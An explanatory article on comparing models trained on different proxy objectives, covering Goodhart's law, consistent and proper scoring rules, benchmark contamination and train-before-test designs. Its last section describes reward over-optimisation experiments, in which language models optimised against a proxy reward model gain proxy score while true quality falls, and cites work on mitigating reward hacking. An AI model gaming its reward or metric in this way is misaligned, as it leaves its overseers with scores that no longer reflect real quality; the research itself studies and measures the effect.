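# Fair comparison of models trained on different proxy objectives

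## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Developers can seldom train a machine-learning model directly on what they want from it, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as how well the model predicts the next word of a text. They or their customers then rank the finished models by another proxy, such as the share of exam questions each one gets right. A fair comparison requires designing that ranking so that the better model wins, regardless of which model's training more closely resembled the test. The problem of designing such a ranking is older than language models. It is easiest to see in ordinary statistical classification, and it also arises in machine translation and weather forecasting.

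Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022), in *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, trained two classifiers on US census records to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. One was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's attributes into a probability and is trained to minimise log loss. The other was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The trees sort people into groups and are grown to minimise Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed those groups are. Lower is better for both measures. On records that neither model had seen, the logistic regression had the lower log loss (0.36 against 0.48), and the random forest had the lower Gini impurity (0.19 against 0.24).

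Both test scores are computed from p, the probability a model gave to the answer that turned out to be true. Log loss averages −ln p over the records, and the Gini score, as Tafvizi and colleagues computed it for the test, averages 1 − p. Lower is better for both. In an invented example with three records, one model gives the true answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.6 every time. The first model has the better Gini score (0.34 against 0.40) but a much worse log loss (1.54 against 0.51), because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, while 1 − p never exceeds 1.

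Tafvizi and colleagues trust neither result for the census models. They attribute the conflict to Goodhart's law, in Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Only the regression was trained on log loss, and only the forest on Gini impurity. They therefore compare the models by AUC, which neither was trained on. AUC is the share of pairs (one high earner, one not) in which the model gives the high earner the higher probability. The two models score nearly the same, 0.89 for the forest and 0.88 for the regression. The Gini comparison is the weaker part of the example because a logistic regression has no groups whose impurity can be measured. Tafvizi and colleagues improvised a version of the measure for it, which they say they do not defend.

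### Proxy objective, metric and true quality

A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that developers train or tune a model to improve, in place of what they actually want. OpenAI gives an example in a post on Goodhart's law. It would like to optimise its language models for helpfulness, but people need time and care to judge how helpful a response is. It therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer, and uses those predictions as the proxy objective.

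A *metric* is a quantity used to score and rank finished models. It may also be the proxy objective that one of them was trained on. *True quality* is what the proxy objective and the metric should both track. Experimenters can only approximate it, using a trusted scorer or expert human judgement. OpenAI acknowledges, for example, that human preferences can miss what people care about.

*Capability* is the wider notion of what a model can do across tasks, whether or not it does them well in a particular use. Nobody observes it directly. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a test-taker who scores six out of ten is not 50% better at maths than one who scores four, and that other scales, such as ratings from head-to-head contests, have versions of the same problem.

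*Learning by Design* (2021) explains that the training objective assigns a value to every possible setting of a model's parameters, and so determines which settings count as successful. Ranking two finished models by an objective that only one was trained on therefore favors that model, because its training searched for parameters that score well on that objective.

One model's training objective can easily be closer to the test metric than another's, often without anyone intending it. Developers choose an objective partly for technical convenience, and one that suits trees may have no natural meaning for a neural network. A team that starts work after a test has become famous can also prepare for it, while a team that finished earlier could not. The exploratory post *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* notes that in most open-source pipelines for one popular method of reinforcement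 learning, the training reward and the reported metric are the same function. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, lists as a recurring concern that some metrics contain a model of their own and give higher scores to outputs that resemble that model's.

### The measurements and the models

*Log loss*, or cross-entropy, is small when a model gives high probability to what actually happens. For a yes-or-no outcome y (1 or 0) and a predicted probability q of a yes, the loss on one example is

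−[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

which is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. A language model incurs the same loss at every *token*, the word or piece of a word that it predicts in one step. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

where the sum runs over the t tokens of the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind choice among four options. Lower is better.

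Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects its perplexity. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring loss per byte of text, since the bytes are the same for every model. Perplexity also depends on the measuring procedure. The same documentation reports that GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 when a text is split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 on the same text when overlapping blocks give the model more of the preceding context. If two models were measured with different procedures, a gap like this could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

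A *base model* is a language model that has only been trained to predict the next word. According to course slides from Vassar College (2025), the model predicts each next word in a large body of text, and gradient descent (many small corrections to its parameters) reduces its error. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, uses requests paired with good replies to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. In *reinforcement learning from a reward*, a scoring function grades the model's outputs, and training makes the highly graded kinds of output more likely. The scoring function is then the proxy objective, and training a model too far towards it can lower true quality, which is known as over-optimisation.

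A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that anyone can use to rank models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces benchmarking to a single technique, splitting data into a training set and a test set. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that classic benchmarks supplied both sets, so every model was trained on the same data before being evaluated on the same test. This kept preparation equal by default. Developers of language models now choose their own training data and treat the choice as part of the design.

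### What goes into a score

A simple sum describes what goes wrong:

S = G + F + ε

S is a model's score on some metric, G is its general ability, F is the number of points it owes to having been fitted to this metric in particular, and ε is noise. For two models A and B the gap between the scores is then

S(A) − S(B) = [G(A) − G(B)] + [F(A) − F(B)] + [ε(A) − ε(B)]

A reader who treats a ranking as a measure of ability wants the difference in G. Repeating the measurement shrinks the difference in ε but not the difference in F, which is the bias.

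Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A has 60 points of general ability and 2 points of fit, while model B has 57 and 8. Leaving noise aside, B wins 65 to 62 even though it is less able by three points. This *rank reversal* occurs whenever B's advantage in fit is larger than A's advantage in ability. If both models had 8 points of fit, or 20, A would lead by three points, the true difference in ability. Models that have been fitted to the metric can therefore still be compared fairly if their fit is equal.

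Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a regression of nearly this form for benchmark accuracy:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

C is the amount of computation spent on a model's initial training, c is the threshold below which models do no better than guessing, and r is the score that guessing earns. N equals 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the number of points by which newer models lead at equal computation. The term in C stands in for G. The term θN stands in for F because developers began around that date to describe training practices that bring in material resembling the tests. But N records only a date, and newer models might be better for some other reason. The regression can measure the lead but can't identify its cause, which would take an experiment that changes the preparation itself.

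The sum also assumes that general ability is one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption to place many models on a common scale, and notes that it is threatened by the possibility that laboratories are optimising for different capabilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar-looking scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability raises performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together only because developers work to improve them all at once. If the contingent world is real, the line between G and F is partly a matter of convention. For example, skill at multiple-choice questions is an ability to someone who needs such questions answered, but mere fit to someone using them to measure how much medicine a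 model knows.

### Three meanings of "better"

Whether a difference in F is a bias therefore depends on the question being asked. "Which model is better?" can mean which performs better as released, which would perform better after equal adaptation, or which better serves a stated purpose.

*Direct evaluation* tests each model as released, with no further training. In the invented example B wins, and a user whose work resembles the test should choose B, regardless of how it gained its eight points. Evaluators have to hold the test conditions equal, and it is easy to miss differences. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that two popular evaluation libraries word multiple-choice questions differently, and that one of them requires a fixed format for the last line of the answer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a strict rule under which the evaluator declares in advance what may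 differ between the arms of a comparison, for instance the model, and keeps the dataset, the scoring protocol and the other declared conditions the same. Even a new version of the scoring software starts a new class of comparisons.

A company that plans to fine-tune whichever model it picks is instead interested in *potential performance*, which is how well each model does after all of them have received the same adaptation to the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) measure this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before scoring it, a design they call *train-before-test* in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. If that brings both invented models to 8 points of fit, A scores 68 and B scores 65. The adaptation has to be large enough, because too little would leave B with most of its initial advantage.

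Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the idea to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. Extending their analogy gives three separate questions: who would win in Mexico City tomorrow, who would win there after everyone had trained at altitude for a season, and who would win at sea level. A single race can settle only one of them.

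The sea-level race corresponds to a stated purpose, a use of the model that the benchmark may reflect poorly. Lambert gives a recent example in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, with headline benchmark scores too close to show which one to use, and people found the differences by working with the models. A purpose can also have several parts, such as accuracy, cost and speed. *Beyond Leaderboards* has the user declare these objectives, then removes any model if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It recommends all the remaining models without ranking them.

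A design that is fair for one of these questions can be unfair for another. Suppose a base model and an instruction-tuned model are given the same exam questions with no training beforehand. The comparison is fair for a member of the public who wants answers today. For a hospital that will fine-tune its choice on its own records, it is unfair to the base model, which may know as much but not be trained to answer questions. Fine-tuning both models on thousands of exam questions first would make the comparison more useful to the hospital. It would also make it less useful to the member of the public, because it removes an advantage that the instruction-tuned model has as released. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and say that comparing potential is not meant to replace direct evaluation.

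The choice of metric for the census models, like the choice of design, depends on what the predictions are for. A lender who multiplies predicted probabilities by sums of money needs probabilities that are not wildly overconfident. Log loss is close to measuring what that lender needs, so the lender has a reason to prefer the regression, which was trained on it. An agency that only wants to rank people from likely to unlikely should look at the AUC.

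### Leaked answers and random error

Fitting to a metric differs from *contamination*, though the two are easily confused. Dhar and colleagues define contamination as evaluation data entering a model's training, so a contaminated model may have seen the questions on which it will be ranked. A model can be fitted to a metric without seeing those questions, either because it trained on others of the same type or because its developers chose its training data by checking which mixture raised the benchmark score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call these practices *training on the test task* and do not regard them as malpractice, whereas everyone agrees that test answers should not be in the training set.

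Memorised answers and practice with the format call for different remedies. Fresh questions in the same format remove the benefit of memorised answers but not of practice. Giving every model the same fine-tuning evens out the practice, but a model that has seen leaked answers keeps that advantage. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators should treat test data as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. A test that met this strict standard could still be unfair, because a developer can practise for a known format without seeing any test items.

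Random error arises because two training runs of one method give somewhat different models, and two samples of test questions give somewhat different scores. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) examines the common practice of training many models by each of two methods, picking the best of each on a development set, and comparing the two winners on the test. A higher score for one winner does not show that its method is better. A buyer choosing between two finished models can mostly ignore variation between training runs, but still has to account for the sampling of questions. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) recommends repeated evaluations, statistical tests, and tuning every model to the same degree. Unequal tuning belongs under F rather than ε because repetition does not remove it.

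On 1,000 independent questions, the three-point gap between 65% and 62% in the invented example has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a careful evaluator would call the result inconclusive. On 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, and B's lead looks secure even though B is still the less able model.

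## Statistical theory: each metric favours the model fitted to it

A model that predicts tomorrow's rainfall or next quarter's sales usually outputs one number, although the evidence supports a distribution of possible outcomes. That number could be the distribution's mean, its median or one of many other summaries, and the error measure determines which scores best. In this simple setting, statisticians can calculate exactly how much a model gains from being fitted to the metric, and when that gain outweighs another model's better information.

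### The prediction that each error measure rewards

Write Y for the outcome, μ for its mean and x for the number a model reports. The expected squared error is

E(Y − x)² = Var(Y) + (μ − x)²

because the cross term averages to zero. No report can change the variance, and the second term vanishes only when x = μ. Reporting the mean therefore minimises squared error.

For absolute error, imagine raising the report from x by a tiny amount d. The error grows by d whenever the outcome is at or below x and shrinks by d whenever the outcome is above it, so the expected error changes by

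d · [P(Y ≤ x) − P(Y > x)]

Raising the reported value x slightly reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above x. The reduction stops once half lies on each side, so reporting the median minimises expected absolute error.

Quantile loss is α per unit when the report is below the outcome and 1 − α per unit when it is above. By the same argument, the best report is the α-quantile, the value x where P(Y ≤ x) = α. With α = 0.9, a shortfall is penalised nine times as heavily as an equal excess, and the best report is the value that the outcome falls below 90% of the time. A shop that loses more money from empty shelves than from leftover stock has roughly this kind of cost structure.

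Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring function *consistent* for a target, such as the mean, if reporting the target always gives the lowest expected score:

E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

for every distribution of Y, where t is the target's value under that distribution and x is any other report. He takes the term from Murphy and Daan, who wrote in 1985 about weather forecasters. They assumed that a forecaster receives a directive, for example to forecast the expected value, and that the evaluator should choose a measure that rewards following it.

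### An informed model that loses

Suppose a firm wants to predict how many hours a repair will take. Two types of fault are equally common, one taking 2 hours on average and the other 3. Let W be the average for the type of fault being repaired. Given the type, the repair time Y follows an exponential distribution with mean W, so most repairs are short and a few are very long.

Model A takes the fault type as input and predicts the median repair time for that type. An exponential repair time with mean W exceeds x with probability exp(−x/W), which equals one half at x = W ln 2, so A predicts 1.39 hours or 2.08 hours. Model B has no information about the fault and always predicts the overall mean, 2.5 hours.

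An exponential distribution with mean W has variance W², and A's report misses the mean by W(1 − ln 2). Its expected squared error for a given fault is therefore W²[1 + (1 − ln 2)²], or about 1.094 W². The average of W² is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, so A's average squared error is 7.11 hours squared. B reports the overall mean, so its expected squared error is the overall variance, which is the average variance within each type of fault (6.5) plus the variance of the two means (0.25). The total is 6.75 hours squared, which is lower than A's error even though B has no information about the fault.

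For absolute error, the expected miss from reporting x is

E|Y − x| = x − W + 2W exp(−x/W)

When x = W ln 2, the exponential term equals one half and the expression reduces to W ln 2, which averages 1.73 over the two faults. B's absolute error is 1.65 for the quicker fault and 2.11 for the slower one. Its average of 1.88 is higher than A's 1.73, so A now wins.

Dividing A's output by ln 2 turns each median into the corresponding mean, without giving the model new information. One can also change B's output to the median of all repairs, about 1.69 hours. The table shows the expected errors of both versions of each model.

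| Model and report | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| A, median for the fault | 7.11 | 1.73 |
| B, overall mean | 6.75 | 1.88 |
| A, mean for the fault | 6.50 | 1.84 |
| B, overall median | 7.41 | 1.76 |

A wins on both measures when the two models report the same statistic, whether mean or median. B won on squared error because A reported its median and B its mean. Knowing the fault lowers A's squared error by 0.25 (from 6.75 to 6.50), but reporting the median instead of the mean raises it by 0.61 (from 6.50 to 7.11).

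### Announcing the loss or the target

Gneiting obtained more extreme reversals in a simulation of a volatile asset. A statistician who knows how the asset behaves reports its true expected value each day, an optimist always reports 5, and a pessimist always reports 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician. The optimist has the lowest relative error, which divides each absolute error by the forecast.

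The pessimist also wins on absolute percentage error, which divides each forecast's error by the outcome, with a score about one eighteenth of the statistician's. High forecasts score so badly on days when the asset is worth almost nothing that the best policy is to report a number close to zero every day. Gneiting's "Mr. Bayes", who has the statistician's knowledge but chooses the best report for each measure, beats everyone by reporting 0.0000000001, a forecast that contains no information about the asset. Gneiting cites three surveys of organisations in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error.

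Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must tell forecasters in advance either the scoring function, so that they can work out the report that minimises it, or the target, in which case the evaluator must score them with a function consistent for it. In the repair example, A's developers would have known from either one whether to report medians or means. A contest that uses several measures with different targets should accept a separate forecast for each. Gneiting gives the example of a US Census Bureau plan without this provision, which would judge the bureau's population estimates by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. One set of estimates cannot minimise both.

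Forecasters often receive neither piece of information. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, points out that the Livingston survey, the longest-running survey of economists' expectations, asks only for "your forecast" of the change in consumer prices. Other surveys ask what respondents "expect". A statistician would read this as a request for the mean, but an ordinary consumer might not.

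Some targets have no consistent scoring function, so naming the target is not always enough. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst few per cent of cases. If a forecast scores best under each of two distributions, it must also score best under a 50–50 mixture of them, because its expected score there is the average of the other two. But two distributions can have the same conditional value-at-risk while their mixture has a different one, so no scoring function can give the best score to the correct value in all three cases.

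### When the choice of metric cannot change the order

Suppose both models report the mean and are well calibrated, so that whenever a model reports x, the outcomes average x. Its expected squared error is then

E(Y − X)² = Var(Y) − Var(X)

where X is the model's report, which varies from case to case. In the repair example, A's reports of 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.25 and B's constant report has none, which again gives 6.50 and 6.75. The model that distinguishes more between cases wins, provided it stays calibrated. The comparison now measures information.

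Squared error is only one of infinitely many scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. Under mild conditions, they all have the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex curve, and choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Statisticians call these *Bregman functions*. Some charge more for predicting too high than too low, yet the mean remains the best report under every one of them.

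Patton shows that all Bregman functions rank two forecasts of the mean in the same order when three conditions hold. One forecaster must have all the information the other has. Both must use correctly specified models, which can represent the true relationship between their inputs and the mean. Neither model may contain estimation error from fitting its parameters to limited data.

The repair example shows why. A has all of B's information, so it could always output B's number. If A instead reports the true mean given its inputs, a scoring function that is consistent for the mean gives that report a lower expected score than any other number A could compute from those inputs, including B's. This argument does not cover absolute error, which is not consistent for the mean, so A's narrow lead there when both models report means (1.84 to 1.88) need not hold in other examples.

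### Imperfect models

If any one of Patton's conditions fails, the ranking of forecasters can depend on the loss. In one of his examples, a frequent signal moves the outcome up or down by 1, a rare signal lowers it by 5 one time in twenty, and random noise adds a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only the frequent signal and the other only the rare one, and both correctly report the mean given what they see. By the variance formula, their expected squared errors are 2.19 and 2.00, so the forecaster who sees the rare signal ranks higher under squared error. A Bregman loss that weights errors at the high end of the scale heavily enough reverses the ranking.

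Estimation error has a similar effect. Patton simulates a series in which each value depends on the previous five, and fits two models to 36 observations at a time. One model uses all five earlier values. The other uses only two, which makes it wrong but leaves fewer parameters to estimate. The larger model performs better under squared error and similar losses, while the smaller one performs better under more asymmetric losses.

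The consequences for training are more serious. Patton considers an outcome equal to X² plus noise, where the input X has a mean and variance of 1, and a forecaster who wrongly fits a straight line. Minimising squared error gives the line 2X. By his formulas, a Bregman function that puts more weight on low forecasts can instead give 0.75 + X, and one that puts more weight on high forecasts can give −3 + 4X. All three losses are consistent for the mean, and a model that could represent X² would learn the same curve from any of them. A straight line cannot match that curve everywhere, so the training loss determines where its errors fall.

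Each of these lines has the lowest expected loss of any straight line under the loss function used to fit it. If three teams had the same data and the same type of model but trained on different losses, the evaluator's choice among those losses would decide which team won. Naming the target would not solve the problem, because all three teams would already be trying to predict the mean.

Patton therefore keeps only half of Gneiting's rule. He argues that evaluators should announce the exact loss, and that it should be consistent for the target users care about. Forecasters can then train on it if they wish. He adds that training on the announced loss does not always produce the best score, because with limited data another method may give slightly biased but much more stable estimates.

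Patton's data on US inflation from 1982 to 2016 show how this can affect real forecasts. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff beat a panel of professional forecasters, who beat a survey of consumers. Under losses that penalise predicting too high much more than predicting too low, the consumers beat the professionals. With at most 136 quarterly forecasts to compare, none of these differences is statistically significant. Patton also found two individual professionals who ranked in the same order under every loss he tried.

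*Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) develops a test for people who cannot commit to one loss. It checks whether one forecast beats another under every loss consistent for a given target. A forecast that passes is a safe choice for users who weigh errors differently, but many pairs of imperfect forecasts will have no overall winner.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

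A model that reports a probability for every possible outcome does not have to choose between the mean and the median. A *scoring rule* S(P, y) compares the reported distribution P with the outcome y. The rule is *proper* if, when outcomes follow a distribution Q, no report has a lower expected score than Q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that such rules encourage honesty, since forecasters cannot expect to gain by stating probabilities they do not believe.

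The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If the true chance is q, its expected value is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. Log loss is strictly proper as well. The Gini score from the census example (one minus the probability given to the true answer) is not. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected Gini score of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty gets a better score, 0.30. A win on that measure is poor evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate.

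Forecasters often convert scores into *skill scores*, which measure how much a model improves on a simple reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this conversion generally makes a proper scoring rule improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

Proper scoring rules remove much of the problem in the repair example because the evaluator now extracts the target from the model's forecast distribution. Model A's forecast is an exponential distribution with mean W. The evaluator uses its mean to compute squared error and its median to compute absolute error, which gives 6.50 and 1.73, the best figures in their columns of the table. Model B's forecast is an equal mixture of the two exponential distributions, which scores 6.75 and 1.76. Gneiting proves that any consistent scoring function becomes a proper scoring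 rule when the evaluator applies it to the target extracted from the forecast distribution.

Other proper rules compare the whole distribution directly. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the reported probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if it was and 0 if not. This amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, it is the most popular rule in meteorology for real-valued quantities. On the repairs, A's expected CRPS is 1.250 and B's is 1.275.

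Under a proper scoring rule, a perfect forecast will not lose in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about how to rank two imperfect forecasts, even with infinite data. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time, and one model always gives it a probability of 0.1% while another always says 15%. The first model has the better expected Brier score (0.0499 against 0.0575), but the second has the better expected log loss (0.249 against 0.346). The expected Brier score ranks the models by how far their probabilities are from the true one, and 0.1% is closer to 5% than 15% is. Log loss has no upper limit, and it penalises the first model heavily whenever the event happens.

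Neither rule is wrong, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) describes choosing between proper scoring rules as deciding which kind of imperfect forecast is preferable.

Patton finds the same dependence in simulated daily stock returns, where large losses are more common than large gains. He compares a normal distribution fitted to the last 100 days of returns with a forecast that uses those 100 returns as its distribution. The normal distribution scores better under an evenly weighted CRPS, but the observed returns score better when the CRPS puts most of its weight on large losses, which the symmetric normal distribution represents badly.

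### If users really bear the squared error

There is a good argument for accepting B's original win on squared error. In decision theory, which Gneiting uses as his starting point, a loss function represents the cost to someone of acting on a forecast. Suppose the repair firm puts the model's number straight into its schedule, and a two-hour miss costs it four times as much as a one-hour miss. Its average loss per repair is then 7.11 with A and 6.75 with B. In its current form, A's information about the fault does not help the firm, so B is the better product.

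A firm with records of past repairs could cut its cost to 6.50 by correcting A's reports. It would compare them with the actual times, find that repairs take on average about 1.44 times A's reported time, and multiply every report by that number. A single multiplier works here because the median of an exponential distribution is always the same fraction of its mean. It would no longer be enough if the shape of the distribution also changed from one type of fault to another.

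The argument for B also depends on some user having losses that grow with the square of the error. In Gneiting's survey of journals from 2008, 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error. This seems to reflect convention more than evidence about users' losses. If a metric is only a convention, a model's fit to it has no value in itself.

Announcing the loss in advance makes a contest fair only if every competitor can act on it. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, regard the practice as superior in principle, but point out that a data-driven weather model can be trained on the announced loss, while a physics-based model cannot. They instead propose potential CRPS, which applies the same statistical correction to every model's output before scoring it.

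## Experiments with a known true score: what optimisation does to the proxy

In the repair example, formulas gave each model's expected error exactly, but no formula gives the quality of a written answer. To study how a proxy objective diverges from true quality, researchers therefore choose one scorer to stand in for true quality, train a proxy to imitate it, and optimise a language model against the proxy while recording both scores.

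### Keeping the best of 64 answers

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is *best-of-n selection*. The system draws n answers to each question, scores them all with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, its project to answer questions by browsing the web, a best-of-64 system outperformed one trained by reinforcement learning, though the best-of-64 system may have benefited from visiting many more websites.

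Suppose a weak model's answers have a proxy score U and a true quality V. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.3. Then

V = 0.3U + E

where E has a mean of zero and is independent of U. The highest of 64 draws of U averages 2.34. Selecting on U leaves E alone, so the quality of the chosen answers averages 0.3 × 2.34, or 0.70. A stronger model has a mean of 1 on both measures and gives its first answer without any selection.

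| System | Mean proxy score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, one answer | 0 | 0 |
| Weak model, best of 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| Strong model, one answer | 1 | 1 |
| Strong model, best of 64 | 3.34 | 1.70 |

The weak model with selection beats the strong model without it by 1.34 points on the proxy, but loses by 0.30 on quality. Selection raised the weak model's proxy score by 2.34 points, of which only 0.70 are quality and the other 1.64 are fit. The weak model would have to draw about 1,400 answers to every question to match the strong model's quality. In the last row, the strong model gets the same selection, assuming the same spread and correlation, and leads by one point on both measures.

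### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the optimised model π and the model π₀ it started from:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / π₀(x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers x, and KL is measured in nats. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. A system that discards the worse half of its answers doubles the probability of each remaining one, so its KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

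For best-of-n, replace each answer's proxy score by its percentile r, a number between 0 and 1. Before selection, r is uniform. The highest of n draws has density n·r^(n−1), and therefore

KL = ∫₀¹ n·r^(n−1) ln[n·r^(n−1)] dr = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 3.17 nats for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula is exact when no two answers tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives it as an upper bound in general.

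The highest of n normal draws averages roughly √(2 ln n) when n is large, so under best-of-n the proxy score grows roughly with the square root of KL. Most curves in this literature therefore use d = √KL as the horizontal axis.

### A reward model in the role of the human judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracing a curve takes many preference labels, and human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

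They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, first by best-of-n and then by reinforcement learning. Gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly gold reward rises with optimisation and β how quickly those gains shrink. Both depend on the proxy. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, then falls. The fitted best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 7.4 times. Proxy reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress both before and after the peak.

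The fall in gold reward beyond the peak is called *reward over-optimisation*, and it can reverse a ranking. If one copy of a model is stopped at the peak and another is trained well beyond it, the second has a higher proxy reward but a lower gold reward.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still predicted the gold scores. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they expect it to fail near that point.

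Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell more slowly. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

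Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a multiple of KL from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Later experiments

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

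σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among the answers, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Each argument of the minimum corresponds to a separate limit. A model that moves K nats from its starting point can raise its average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't point to anything better than the best of those. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation (ln 10).

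Their experiment repeats the 2022 design with current models. The gold scorer is a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons runs from 600 to 300,000, and for each of 128 test prompts the proxies choose among up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward fits a straight line in √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. A line in ln M fits nearly as well (0.990), so the two can't be distinguished from this series, but growth in proportion to √M (0.803) or M (0.571) is clearly wrong. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fits better than ln M. The pattern also held when random noise flipped a third of the preference labels, although the fit was looser.

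Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a reward resembles using noisy comparisons to pick from a set of draws from a normal distribution, which is close to the 64-sample example. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed pool of answers. They did not train the language model, and they left human preferences for future work.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rank reversal among three reward models, each trained on 40,000 comparisons and used to choose among up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Of the three, the standard reward model gave its own choices the highest proxy scores, but the gold scorer gave those choices the lowest scores. The paper's proposed method had the highest gold reward. The comparison is weaker evidence because the gold scorer, a 7-billion-parameter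 model, came from the same collection of preference data as the three reward models.

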